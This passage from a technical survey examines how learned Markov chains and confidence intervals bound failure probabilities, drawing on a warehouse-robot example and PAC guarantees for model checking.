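where $\bar s$ is the start distribution and $r$ lists the probabilities of moving directly to the failure state. Nothing in the formula limits $d$ to the length of the rollouts. A company that tested a language-model agent with a budget of 50 steps can compute its failure or success rate at 200. To do so, it must assume that an agent in a given state at step 150 behaves like one in the same state at step 20. An agent that has been retrying for 100 steps may well be stuck for good, in which case the chain overestimates its chances. The held-out test of TraceToChain doesn't settle this, because it compared the chain with test runs only at horizons that those runs covered.

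A per-run collision probability can also be extrapolated to many runs if the runs are independent. At 0.001 collisions per run, the chance of at least one collision in a day of 200 runs is $1 - 0.999^{200}$, or 18%. Now suppose one robot in ten has a misaligned camera that causes a collision in 1% of its runs, while the others never collide. The average is still 0.001, but the chance that a randomly chosen robot collides during the day is only about 9%, because the collisions are concentrated in a few robots. Each misaligned robot still collides at ten times the average rate. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that when runs share a hidden condition, the independent calculation never underestimates the chance of at least one collision. An operator can check the independence assumption by comparing the share of days without a collision to $0.999^{200}$.

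A fitted chain can also predict the effect of a change before anyone makes it. Suppose a new sensor would halve the probability of going from Near to Late, from 0.1 to 0.05. Solving the equations with the new value gives a failure probability of 0.0005 instead of 0.001. Counting can't provide this number, but the calculation assumes that the sensor doesn't change the other probabilities. If the sensor prevented only the mild cases of late braking, the collision probability for the remaining cases would double to 10%, and the failure probability would stay at 0.001. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends such calculations for deciding which changes deserve a new round of testing.

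After data collection has ended, an operator who kept the rollouts can answer new questions by counting as well as by using the chain, though people often cite this as an advantage of the chain. For example, the operator can estimate the probability that a run has more than three encounters with people as the share of rollouts with more than three. The chain is more convenient if someone discarded the recordings and kept only the table of counts.

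With either method, asking many questions weakens the certificate. An operator who computes 20 bounds at 95% confidence should expect up to one of them to be wrong on average. To be 95% confident in all 20 at once, the operator can compute each at 99.75%, which raises the upper limit for the collision probability from 0.0048 to 0.0082.

### Sequences that no single rollout contains

The chain can assign a probability to a sequence of events that no rollout contains, by joining the beginning of one rollout to the end of another. Suppose each of the 20 late brakings in data set B happened in a different rollout. Counting gives an estimate of zero for the probability of two late brakings in one rollout, with a 95% upper limit of 0.0030.

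On the fitted chain, let $h$ be the probability that a run starting in Clear reaches Late at least once. The robot goes to Near with probability 200/1,200, or 1/6, and from there either brakes late or returns to Clear:

$$h = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(0.1 + 0.9\,h).$$

This gives $h = 1/51$, or about 0.0196. In data set B the robot always returns to Clear after braking late, and the chain's probabilities from there are the same as at the start of a run. The probability of at least two late brakings is therefore $h^2$, or about 0.0004. If the Markov property holds, this is a much better estimate than zero, and the operator didn't have to wait for the event to happen.

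Suppose instead that one run in ten uses a robot with a worn brake, which brakes late every time a person comes close, and that the other robots never brake late. The expected counts are exactly those of data set B, with 200 encounters, 20 of them followed by late braking. But a robot that has braked late once now does so at every later encounter. One run in 36 has at least two encounters, so the probability of two late brakings in a run is 0.1/36, or about 0.0028, which is seven times the chain's figure. For three late brakings, the probability is about 60 times the chain's figure.

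A thousand rollouts with worn brakes would contain about three runs with repeated late braking on average, so an operator who looked for them would probably notice, though there is a 6% chance that none would occur. The fitted chain wouldn't reveal them, because the table of counts doesn't record which moves belong to the same rollout. Twenty late brakings can give the same chain whether they occur in 20 rollouts or in ten. If a robot instead slows down for the rest of its run after braking late, a second late braking may be almost impossible, and the estimate of 0.0004 is too high.

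Patients at the same stage of disease also differ in lasting ways. *An Overview and Recent Developments in the Analysis of Multistate Processes* (Gorfine, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reviews models that represent such differences with random effects, which are hidden quantities that vary from patient to patient. A similar model could give each robot its own tendency to brake late. To estimate how much robots differ, the operator would need a log that identifies the robot in each encounter and includes several encounters per robot.

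### Learned chains against direct sampling

The chain can at best match counting on the overall failure probability, and it needs extra assumptions elsewhere. *Learning probabilistic models for model checking* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) gives the most detailed comparison of the two in practice. It is an extended version of the study that introduced the group's genetic algorithm, and it uses six systems from the benchmark collection of the model checker PRISM, along with randomly generated Markov chains. All of these have known models, so the true probabilities are available.

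One study learned chains with AAlergia and with its own genetic algorithm, used PRISM to compute the probability of each property, and compared the results with statistical model checking, which estimates the probability directly from samples. Each method had the same amount of time, from 30 seconds up to 30 minutes, and accuracy was measured by the error relative to the true probability. The genetic algorithm usually beat AAlergia, but statistical model checking was significantly more accurate than both. Learning worked well for small systems, such as random chains with eight states, but could be far off for larger ones. In some cases the error went up and down as the learners received more data, so a user who didn't know the true probability couldn't tell when to stop.

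The identity explains part of this result. When a learner merges two states, it adds their counts. If the runs are complete, the merged chain still gives the observed share of runs that reach a given final state. Learning can't improve on that estimate, and the time spent learning could have gone into collecting more samples.

Learning from the full data would have taken days for egl, a protocol in which two parties who don't trust each other exchange signatures on a contract, so Wang and colleagues reduced the data to two predicates taken from the property. In one configuration, the true probability of an outcome unfair to party A was 0.516, and the true probability of one unfair to party B was 0.484. Sampling gave 0.505 and 0.472. Both learners gave 0.496 and 0.504, which reverses the order of the two parties. In another configuration, where the true values were almost equal, the learned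 chains were off by 0.039, while the larger of the two sampling errors was 0.025.

On the brp protocol, which resends lost parts of a file, the learned models returned a probability of 0 because the properties were so unlikely that no sampled run satisfied them, as with collisions in data set B. Plain sampling was ineffective too, so neither method had an advantage on rare failures in this comparison. Wang and colleagues suggest combining learning with importance sampling, which makes rare events more frequent in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards.

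On lse, the leader-election protocol, sampling reproduced the jumps that the learned chains smoothed out. Wang and colleagues suspect that the learning algorithms merged states that can never lead to success with states that will.

Merging can also smooth out a jump, because the merged state doesn't record how many steps have passed. Suppose a process always takes four steps, which all look the same in the log. The probability of having finished is 0 after three steps and 1 after four. A chain that merges the steps into one state leaves that state with probability 1/4 at each step, so it gives a probability of 0.58 after three steps and 0.68 after four. Both the chain and the process eventually finish with probability 1, as the identity requires, so the only error is in the timing.

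The more recent held-out test of TraceToChain includes counting as a baseline but can't show that the chain does better. Its developers didn't report how well the observed success curve of the 200 fitting runs predicted that of the 200 test runs. Near a success rate of one half, the difference between the rates in two sets of 200 runs has a standard error of 0.05, so counting would probably have missed the test curve by about as much as the chain did.

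### Systems that cannot be restarted

Estimating how often a system fails by direct sampling requires many independent runs from the same start, but a water-treatment plant can't be reset a thousand times. Wang and colleagues argue that learning is still useful for such systems, where an analyst may have a single long recording and no reliable model. Their learning algorithms for this setting predict the next observation from recent ones and select how much history to use.

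Wang and colleagues tested this on the Secure Water Testbed, a real plant that purifies raw water. They chose three of its roughly 50 sensors, learned a model of how each one's readings change, and applied the models to 7,000 readings from another day. On average, the models assigned the actual next reading a probability of over 0.97 for two sensors and 0.99 for the third. All three models were first-order Markov chains, which they attribute to the slow, smooth changes in the readings.

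Slow changes also make the task easy. If a sensor switches between two levels once every 200 readings on average, a model that uses only this rate scores 0.97. The test shows that the chains predict ordinary operation well from one reading to the next. It didn't involve a failure probability, and the true failure probability is unknown.

A similar identity holds for long recordings. Over a single run, the system enters each state as often as it leaves it, give or take one. The long-run share of time that a fitted first-order chain spends in a state is therefore almost exactly the share in the log, so counting would again have been enough. The chain is useful for predicting the near future, such as how likely a tank is to overflow within the next hour given its current level. The log may contain only a few earlier times when the tank was at that level and an hour of data followed, but the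 chain can combine transitions from the whole recording. If the tank never overflowed in the recording, the chain gives a probability of zero here too.

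## Confidence intervals on transitions, and what they imply for the failure probability

The fitted chain's failure probability of zero for data set B is based on only 20 late brakings. If one late braking in ten led to a collision, all 20 would still be harmless about 12% of the time. A confidence interval gives a range for each transition probability, and together these ranges bound the failure probability.

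### Bounding one row of the matrix

Each row of the transition matrix holds the probabilities of the moves out of one state. Suppose the robot left a state $n$ times and made a particular move $k$ of those times, and the operator accepts a probability $\delta$ that the limit is wrong. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = \delta.$$

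At this $p$, a count of $k$ or less has probability exactly $\delta$. For $k = 0$, $p$ is $1 - \delta^{1/n}$, so the 95% upper limit on the probability of moving from Late to Collision is $1 - 0.05^{1/20}$, or 0.139. The method assumes that the departures are independent, they all have the same probabilities, and $n$ was fixed in advance.

Hoeffding's inequality has a simpler formula under the same assumptions:

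$$p \le \frac{k}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For Late, this gives 0.274, about twice as much. The inequality holds for averages of any bounded quantity, and it does not account for how little counts of rare events vary. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) uses Clopper–Pearson in all its experiments because its intervals are typically tighter.

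A bound by Weissman and colleagues covers the whole row at once. If a state has $m$ possible next states, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the absolute errors in the row add up to at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\big((2^m - 2)/\delta\big)}{n}}.$$

When a state has two possible next states, the errors in their estimated probabilities are equal in size, so each is at most half the whole-row bound on their sum. This half is the two-sided Hoeffding bound. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) point out this equivalence in *What Are the Odds?* and advise against the whole-row bound, which scales poorly with the number of next states.

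Dirichlet credible intervals start from a prior, a distribution over possible rows that represents beliefs before the data. If the prior counts as $\alpha$ imaginary observations of each move, the updated distribution of a single probability is

$$\text{Beta}\big(k + \alpha,\; n - k + \alpha(m-1)\big).$$

With only 20 observations and no collision, the choice of prior noticeably changes the 95% upper limit for Late. The limit is 0.133 with $\alpha = 1$ and two possible next states, 0.090 with $\alpha = 1/2$ instead, and 0.117 with $\alpha = 1$ and all five states allowed as next states. The 95% is a probability given the prior. Unlike a confidence level, it doesn't guarantee that the method is right 95% of the time for every true value. For rarely visited states, the intervals in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* are up to 0.34 wide.

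A bootstrap over whole rollouts draws 1,000 rollouts from the log at random, with replacement, then refits the chain and recomputes the failure probability. It repeats this many times and takes the 95th percentile of the results as the upper limit. This method allows any dependence between the steps of a rollout, but on data set B it returns zero, because no resample contains a collision. If the true failure probability were 0.001, about 37% of data sets of 1,000 rollouts would contain no collision, and the bootstrap limit would be too low for each of them. On data set A the limit is 0.003, below the Clopper–Pearson limit of 0.0047, which the certificate for that data set rounds up to 0.0048. Adding a constant to every count, as TraceToChain does, makes the limit positive, but on data set B the constant largely determines the limit.

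### Computing the worst case

An interval Markov chain gives each transition probability as a range. The upper limit on the failure probability is the highest failure probability of any chain within these ranges. To find it, a model checker starts with a failure estimate of 1 for Collision and 0 for every other state, then updates the estimates until they settle. In each update, it gives every next state its lowest allowed probability, then assigns the remainder to the next states in order of their current failure estimates, highest first, filling each up to its upper limit. Suppose a state leads to Collision with probability between 0 and 0.1, to Near with 0.2 to 0.5 and to Clear with 0.4 to 0.7. The lowest values add up to 0.6. The model checker adds 0.1 of the remaining 0.4 to Collision and 0.3 to Near, so the worst-case probabilities are 0.1 for Collision, 0.5 for Near and 0.4 for Clear.

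The warehouse chain is small enough for a formula. Write $p_N$ for the probability of moving from Clear to Near, $p_L$ for Near to Late and $p_C$ for Late to Collision. Solving the same equations as before gives a failure probability of

$$\frac{p_N\, p_L\, p_C}{1 - p_N + p_N\, p_L\, p_C}.$$

The failure probability rises with each of the three transition probabilities, so it is highest when all three are at their upper confidence limits. Calinescu and colleagues used formulas of this kind in their 2016 work on formal verification with confidence intervals.

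The failure limit holds whenever all three row limits hold, and the chance that at least one of them is wrong is at most the sum of their individual error probabilities. For 95% confidence overall, the operator can therefore allow each row an error probability of 0.05/3, or 1 in 60. One limit per row is enough because each state has only two possible next states, whose probabilities add up to 1. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) similarly sets the level of each Clopper–Pearson interval for a vision system according to the confidence wanted in the model checker's final answer.

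| Move | Count in B | Estimate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear to Near | 200 of 1,200 | 0.167 | 0.191 |
| Near to Late | 20 of 200 | 0.100 | 0.155 |
| Late to Collision | 0 of 20 | 0 | 0.185 |

With these limits, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.0067 on the failure probability. Counting collisions directly in the same 1,000 rollouts gives $1 - 0.05^{1/1000}$, or 0.0030, without the chain's assumption that the robot has no other route to Collision.

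### Why the chain's limit is more than twice as high

Raising the probabilities one at a time shows where the gap comes from. Allocating the whole 5% to Late and treating the other two estimates as exact would give 0.0028, about the same as counting. Allocating only a third of the 5% to Late raises this to 0.0037. Raising the probability of late braking to its limit then gives 0.0057, and doing the same for the probability of an encounter gives 0.0067.

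The limit is valid, but its real confidence is much higher than the stated 95% because it assumes the worst case in all three rows at once. If all three true probabilities were at their limits, each row would have a 1 in 60 chance of producing a count as low as the one observed. If the rows are independent, the chance of all three doing so would be about 1 in 216,000. Counting collisions directly also shows that the limit is conservative. If the true failure probability were 0.0067, there would be no collisions in 1,000 runs only 0.12% of the time.

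The operator can reduce the excess by splitting the allowance unequally. With 4% for Late and 0.5% for each of the other rows, the limit falls to 0.0060. The operator must choose the split before seeing the data, because trying several and keeping the lowest result would raise the chance of error. Meggendorfer and colleagues also multiply the rows' confidence levels instead of adding their errors, on the grounds that the rows are independent. In the warehouse, this lowers the limit only from 0.00671 to 0.00667.

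Estimating fewer probabilities helps more. Meggendorfer and colleagues suggest treating a stretch of the chain as a single step if only its exits matter. The robot reaches Late only from Near, so an encounter can be treated as one step that ends in Clear or Collision. The log has 200 encounters and no collisions. Splitting the allowance between the two remaining rows gives a limit of 0.0042. If the operator also merges Clear into the stretch, each rollout becomes a single step that ends in Done or Collision, and the limit is 0.0030. This is the tightest version of the interval chain, and it amounts to counting the rollouts that end in Collision.

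The choice of interval can hide this. All limits below are for data set B at 95%.

| Method | Late to Collision alone | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson, three rows | 0.139 | 0.0067 |
| Hoeffding, three rows | 0.274 | 0.017 |
| Whole-row bound, three rows | 0.304 | 0.019 |
| Dirichlet, one imaginary count per possible move | 0.133 | 0.0028 |
| Bootstrap over rollouts | 0 | 0 |
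| Counting, Clopper–Pearson | – | 0.0030 |
| Counting, Hoeffding | – | 0.039 |

When Hoeffding is used for both methods, the chain appears to more than halve the limit, from 0.039 to 0.017, only because Hoeffding's bound is loose for probabilities near zero. The Dirichlet figure is the 95th percentile of the failure probability over chains drawn from the posterior distributions. It avoids combining three worst cases, but uniform priors on the rows favour small failure probabilities even without data.

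### Tighter intervals, and intervals without a guarantee

Meggendorfer and colleagues measured how far better statistical methods reduce the number of samples needed on benchmark models with known transitions but unknown probabilities. Replacing Hoeffding with Clopper–Pearson cut the number needed for a given precision by a factor of 1.2 to 1.44. Leaving out probabilities that can't affect the answer and merging steps reduced it further. Together, the improvements matched the baseline's precision on nine concrete questions with 2 to 134 times fewer samples. In the most extreme case, they needed 455 samples instead of 61,140.

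Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, use intervals to choose a policy while data are still coming in. They compare Hoeffding intervals with linearly updating intervals, which start from a wide range and a strength $s$, the number of imaginary observations behind it. After $k$ moves in $n$ departures, each end $e$ of the range becomes

$$e' = \frac{s\,e + k}{s + n}.$$

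The method uses a smaller $s$ if the data contradict the current interval, so a wrong interval can widen again. With the paper's settings, the interval for Late to Collision in data set B ends at about 0.20, and the worst-case failure probability is about 0.0060. This is similar to the Clopper–Pearson result, but it has no confidence level. In the paper's experiments, the new intervals led to good policies soonest, and those policies usually, but not always, performed better than their predicted worst case. Policies based on point estimates more often performed worse than predicted.

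*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) acknowledges that such intervals may miss the true model. Its experiments set the starting strength to zero. The formula then makes both ends of the interval equal to the observed share $k/n$, so the upper limit for Late in data set B would again be zero.

Suilen and colleagues' formula for the Hoeffding variant also has a problem. As printed, it divides the width of the interval by the number of transitions, when it should divide the error allowance. Larger models would then get narrower intervals, so the claimed guarantee doesn't follow.

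### The number of visits is random

The operator fixed the number of rollouts at 1,000, but the number of late brakings, 20, wasn't fixed in advance. Although each late braking's outcome can be treated as an independent draw, the number of draws can depend on their outcomes, because a collision ends the run and a recovered robot may brake late again. The Clopper–Pearson guarantee assumes a fixed $n$, so it doesn't strictly apply. In the warehouse the effect is slight, since a recovered robot returns to Late in only about 2% of cases.

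A simple repair is to decide in advance to use only the first 15 late brakings, and to set the limit to 1 if fewer occur. With an allowance of 1 in 60, this raises the limit for Late from 0.185 to 0.239. Counting collisions per rollout needs no repair because the number of rollouts was set in advance.

The problem is more serious if the operator decides when to stop by looking at the results. Suppose the true failure probability is 0.003, and the operator keeps testing until the 95% limit falls below 0.003. This happens after 998 rollouts without a collision, about 1,580 with one, or about 2,100 with two. The chance of having stopped with a wrong limit is 5% by 998 rollouts, 7.6% by about 1,580 and 9.4% by about 2,100. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) prove that, for some true probabilities,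 common types of interval are certain to be wrong at some point if recomputed after every sample. They found that most earlier methods that alternate between sampling and checking, including that of Suilen and colleagues, reuse the full error allowance at every check, so their correctness proofs fail. They couldn't find a case where the Hoeffding-based programs reliably gave wrong answers, because Hoeffding intervals are so wide.

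Their solution is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with probability $1-\delta$, however long the sampling lasts. One version tests every candidate value $q$ by comparing how well $q$ explains the outcomes with how well a running prediction, made before each outcome, explains them. If $q$ is the true value, the ratio has a probability of at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$, so the method discards any $q$ for which it exceeds this level. After $n$ visits without a collision, and with a uniform starting prediction, the upper limit is

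$$1 - \left(\frac{\delta}{n+1}\right)^{1/n}.$$

For the 20 late brakings and an allowance of 1 in 60, this is 0.30. Using such sequences for all three rows raises the chain's limit from 0.0067 to about 0.016, but lets the operator stop at any time and for any reason. If samples are available on demand, the sequences can also greatly reduce the number needed. Kueffner and colleagues needed about 50 times fewer samples on average than the earlier sound method.

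### A thousand rollouts from 50 tasks

All these limits assume that the observations are independent. For the row intervals, the observations are visits to a state, including visits within the same rollout. Suilen and colleagues justify the assumption with the Markov property, so it fails if the abstraction hides something that persists between visits. When one robot in ten had a worn brake and braked late at every encounter, the standard error of the late-braking probability estimated from the 200 encounters was about 18% larger than the usual formula gives. The effect is small because most warehouse runs with an encounter have only one. The formula could understate the standard error by much more for a language-model agent that visits the same state 30 times in a run.

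Dependence between rollouts can raise the limit far more. Suppose the operator drew 50 delivery tasks at random and recorded 20 rollouts of each, none with a collision. If the task makes no difference to the risk, these are 1,000 independent rollouts and the limit is 0.0030. At the other extreme, each task either always ends in a collision or never does. Repeating a task then adds no information, so the operator has only 50 independent observations and the limit is $1 - 0.05^{1/50}$, or 0.058, about 19 times as high.

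The limit of 0.058 holds for any mixture of tasks, because the average failure probability of a run can't exceed the share of tasks in which at least one of 20 runs fails. It is also the tightest possible without further assumptions. If 5.8% of tasks always failed, the operator would have a 5% chance of drawing 50 tasks that include none of them.

Statisticians often summarise clustering with a correlation $\rho$ between runs of the same task. With 20 runs per task, the effective number of runs is roughly

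$$\frac{1000}{1 + 19\rho}.$$

At $\rho = 0.1$ this is about 345, which gives a limit of roughly 0.0087. But the operator can't estimate $\rho$ from data set B, because a log without collisions contains no information on whether collisions cluster. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* suggests comparing the share of tasks in which all $k$ runs succeed with the $k$-th power of the overall success rate. In data set B both numbers are 1, whatever the value of $\rho$. The operator could estimate $\rho$ from late brakings instead, but these may cluster differently from collisions.

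Runs that share a prompt or random seed may not be independent either. Twenty runs of a deterministic agent with the same prompt and simulated environment produce the same trajectory, so they count as one sample. For a bootstrap, the operator has to resample whole tasks, because resampling individual rollouts treats runs of the same task as independent. With 1,000 rollouts, running 1,000 tasks once each supports a much stronger certificate than running 50 tasks 20 times each.

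### One long recording

A system that cannot be restarted produces a single trajectory in which each observation depends on the one before. How much information the trajectory provides depends on how quickly the influence of earlier states fades. The mixing time measures this speed as the number of steps needed, from any starting state, for the probability of every event to come within 1/4 of its long-run value.

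The sensor in the earlier example switches between two levels once every 200 readings on average, so its mixing time is 69 readings. For estimating the share of time it spends at the high level, 7,000 readings give about as much information as 35 independent ones. The usual 95% margin of error is therefore about 0.17, while ignoring the dependence would give 0.012.

Operators don't know the mixing time in advance, and older bounds required them to assume one. Karagulyan and Alquier (2026), in *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains*, estimate a related quantity from the recording itself, the pseudo-spectral gap

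$$\gamma_{ps} = \max_{k \ge 1} \frac{\gamma\big((P^*)^k P^k\big)}{k}.$$

Here $P$ is the transition matrix, $P^*$ is the matrix of the chain run backwards, and the gap $\gamma$ is one minus the second-largest eigenvalue. A gap near 1 means that the chain's state soon depends very little on where it started. The sensor's gap is 0.0199. The bounds concern the average error of a prediction rule, and in simulations the bounds using the estimated gap were almost as tight as those using the true gap.

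The gap enters through an inequality by Paulin. For a quantity between 0 and 1 with variance $V$, the average over $n$ steps misses its long-run value by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most

$$2e^{-x}, \quad \text{where } x = \frac{\gamma_{ps}\, n\, \varepsilon^2}{20\,\varepsilon + 8V + 8V/(n\gamma_{ps})}.$$

Even if the operator knew the sensor's gap exactly, 7,000 readings would give a 95% margin of 0.62, which is too wide to be informative about a share of one half. A margin of 0.1 would take about 74,000 readings.

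Estimating the gap is even harder. Karagulyan and Alquier's guarantee for the estimate weakens as the chain's rarest state takes up a smaller share of its time in the long run, and states that matter for safety are usually rare. Even for the sensor, which spends half its time at each level, the exponent in the guarantee for an estimate within 50% reaches 1 only after about a million readings.

Karagulyan, Kasprzak and Alquier (2026), in *Minimax estimation of the pseudo-spectral gap of continuous Markov chains*, extend the method to continuous measurements. To be safe, they subtract a correction from the estimated gap. For a single measured variable at 95% confidence, this correction exceeds 1, the largest possible gap, when the recording is shorter than roughly 37,500 steps, which makes the interval infinitely wide. The interval, which they call "essentially asymptotic", is also guaranteed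 only when the logarithm of the recording's length exceeds a constant that depends on the unknown system, so an operator can't check whether a given recording is long enough.

Learning all the transition probabilities from one recording has the same two obstacles. Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains*, showed that for any method, the necessary length depends on the spectral gap and on the long-run probability of the rarest state. Banerjee, Honnappa and Rao (2024), in *Offline Estimation of Controlled Markov Chains*, study logs in which a policy chose the actions, possibly using the whole history, as a language-model agent does. With $d$ states and $k$ actions, the number of steps needed grows in proportion to $d^2k$ if the process mixes fast, and roughly to $d^2k^2$ under their weaker mixing conditions. They warn against assuming that the logged policy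 was Markovian, because this makes the data look more informative than they are.

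## PAC guarantees for learned chains and the assumptions they need

An operator computes a confidence interval after collecting the rollouts. With a PAC guarantee ("probably approximately correct"), the operator chooses the accuracy first, and a formula gives the number of rollouts it takes. For an estimate $\hat\gamma$ of a probability $\gamma$, the guarantee is

$$\Pr\big(|\hat\gamma - \gamma| > \varepsilon\big) \le \delta.$$

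With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the estimate is within 0.1 of the true value with probability at least 95%. As with a confidence level, this probability is over the rollouts the operator collects, not over the robot's next run.

A PAC guarantee is more useful when it covers more questions, because people use a learned chain to answer questions that nobody had asked when the rollouts were collected. *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains* (Bazille, Genest and colleagues, 2020) establishes which sets of questions such a guarantee can cover. Its results assume that the real system is a Markov chain, and that the analyst knows its states and can reset it to the start.

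### One failure property

The cheapest guarantee, their Theorem 3, covers a single question: does the system reach the failure state before it returns to its start state? To apply it to the warehouse, add a state Start that the robot visits once per run, and treat Done as a return to Start. An unadjusted chain reproduces the observed share of failed runs, so any guarantee for that share also holds for the chain. Bazille and colleagues stop sampling once the number of runs $n$ satisfies

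$$n \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\left[\frac14 - \left(\left|\tfrac12 - \hat\gamma\right| - \tfrac23\varepsilon\right)^2\right].$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this never takes more than 185 runs, and 46 are enough if none of them fails. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula. For a version of the egl contract-signing protocol with 1.7 quadrillion states, about 38,000 runs were enough at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.001$.

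This guarantee doesn't require a list of the possible transitions. It doesn't require the Markov property either, because it comes from counting failures and also applies to the chain.

### No chain is accurate for every linear-time formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs, and its formulas can refer to any number of steps. Bazille and colleagues proved that no learning method gives a PAC guarantee for all LTL formulas, however many runs it uses. Their proof requires only a slight error in one transition probability.

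For example, suppose a coin's true probability of heads is 0.5 and the learned one is 0.51. An enormous LTL formula can express "at least 50.5% of the first 100,000 tosses are heads". This property has a probability of less than 0.1% for the real coin and more than 99.9% for the learned coin. More data would bring the learned probability closer to 0.5, but a formula about more tosses would again have very different probabilities for the two coins.

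A single LTL formula is much easier to handle. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) estimates its probability by sampling runs of a fixed length, long enough that stopping there changes the expected answer by at most $\varepsilon$. Sampling adds a second error of at most $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, 738 runs keep the total error within 0.1 at 95% confidence. The required length depends on the unknown chain, so someone has to assume or find it.

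### What branching-time properties cover

Formulas in computation tree logic (CTL) describe which futures are possible from a state, such as "some path from here leads to a collision" or "every path from here ends in Done". Whether a formula is true in a state depends only on the support, the set of possible transitions. Given the support, every question about probability, except those about the next move, reduces to how likely a run is to reach one set of states while staying inside another.

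A chain with five states has 32 sets of states and so at most 1,024 pairs of these sets. Because the list of questions is finite, a single chain can be accurate on all of them, which makes a guarantee for all of CTL possible.

A guarantee for "all CTL properties" does not cover the probability of at least two late brakings in a run, because that requires keeping track of the first one. It also does not cover the probability of a collision within 50 moves. Bazille and colleagues also exclude formulas that contain probability thresholds, such as "reach a state where the collision risk is above 5%". If the true risk in some state is exactly 5%, even a tiny error can change the answer from 0 to 1.

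The CTL guarantee also requires the analyst to know which transitions are possible (the support), and the log can't supply this. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) proves that the chain most likely to have generated a recorded run contains only the moves in that run, apart from any parts that can't be reached from the chain's start. Bazille and colleagues therefore take the support as given and use smoothing, with a constant small enough to add at most a tenth to the statistical error.

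### Conditioning

Even with the right support, a small error in one row can cause a large error in the answer. Bazille and colleagues show this with a three-state chain. From state 1, the system moves to states 2 and 3 with probability $\tau$ each, and otherwise stays in state 1. States 2 and 3 are final, so the system reaches state 2 with probability 0.5, whatever the value of $\tau$.

Let $\tau = 0.001$, and suppose the learned chain gives 0.0005 for the move to state 2 and 0.0015 for the move to state 3. The errors in the row add up to only $\eta = 0.001$. But the learned chain reaches state 2 with probability

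$$\frac{0.0005}{0.0005 + 0.0015} = 0.25.$$

In general the learned answer is $\frac12 - \frac{\eta}{4\tau}$. If $\tau$ could be arbitrarily small, no fixed accuracy in the transition probabilities would be enough.

Conditioning measures this magnification. Let $R$ be the set of states from which a run can still reach the failure state, leaving out the failure state itself. Let $C_\ell$ be the lowest probability, over all starting points in $R$, of leaving $R$ within $\ell$ steps, and choose the smallest $\ell$ for which $C_\ell$ is above zero. If two chains have the same support and the absolute errors in every row add up to at most $\eta$, then

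$$|\gamma - \hat\gamma| < B\,\eta, \qquad B = \frac{\ell}{C_\ell}.$$

Here $B$ is the conditioning. (Bazille and colleagues call $C_\ell$ the conditioning, so for them a small value is bad.) In the example, $R$ contains only state 1, which the system leaves with probability 0.002 at each step. So $B$ is 500, and the bound on the error is 0.5, twice the actual error of 0.25. This value of $B$ is also the average number of steps the system spends in state 1, and the wrong probabilities can take effect at each one.

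Nobody knows the true chain's conditioning, but the two chains have symmetric roles in the theorem, so one can compute $B$ from the learned chain. To cover all of CTL, the method takes the highest $B$ over all sets of target states. Their Theorem 6 then requires the number of visits to every state to be at least

$$\left(\tfrac{11}{10}B\right)^2$$

times the number that the one-property formula gives for that state's transition probabilities, with $\delta$ divided among the states that have more than one possible next state.

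The warehouse chain is well conditioned for estimating whether a run ends in Collision. A robot in Near can't finish or collide in one move, but it does one or the other within two moves with probability 0.755, so $B$ is 2/0.755, or 2.65. The bound is still nearly useless for a failure probability of one in a thousand. An error of at most 0.001 would require the errors in each row to total less than 0.0004. For Late, this takes about five million late brakings, or 250 million rollouts, while the one-property formula requires about 12,300 rollouts. The bound treats an error in Late as if every run went there, but only about 2% do.

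Bazille and colleagues measured how many observed moves the stronger guarantee requires on five small systems, at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The table gives their results.

| System | States | One failure property | All of CTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 191 | 1,463 |
| 2 | 3 | 991 | 4,159 |
| 3 | 30 | 2,753 | 8,404 |
| 4 | 64 | 1,386 | 1,872,863 |
| 5 | 200 | 18,335 | 79,823 |

On four of the systems, covering all of CTL took between three and eight times as many observations. System 4, which has nine components that fail and get repaired, took more than 1,000 times as many. All nine components are almost never broken at once, and the states most important to a safety analyst are usually rare like this one. One can estimate the probability of reaching such a state without observing it, but CTL also includes questions about what happens afterwards, and answering those requires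 observing the system in that state many times.

Some later work claims the same guarantee without accounting for conditioning. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness* (2021) cites Theorem 6 for all CTL properties but sets the factor $(\frac{11}{10}B)^2$ to 1, because it says the factor only corrects for smoothing, which the method doesn't use. But the three-state example contains no smoothing and its error still grows from 0.001 to 0.25, so the guarantee for all of CTL doesn't follow without the factor.

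### From single errors to the total for a row

The conditioning bound depends on the total error in a row. In the conference version of their paper, Bazille and colleagues prove that each estimate in a row is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, then use $\varepsilon$ as a bound on the total error without an intermediate step.

Multiplying $B$ by the largest error in any single transition probability can give a bound smaller than the actual error in the failure probability. Suppose a state leads to four others with probability 1/4 each, and that failure is certain from two of them and impossible from the other two. A learned chain might give the first two 0.35 each and the others 0.15 each. No estimate is off by more than 0.1, but the learned chain's failure probability is 0.7 instead of 0.5. Theorem 6 uses a refined conditioning that leaves out states from which failure is certain, so $B$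 is 1 here and the bound is 0.1, while the actual error is 0.2.

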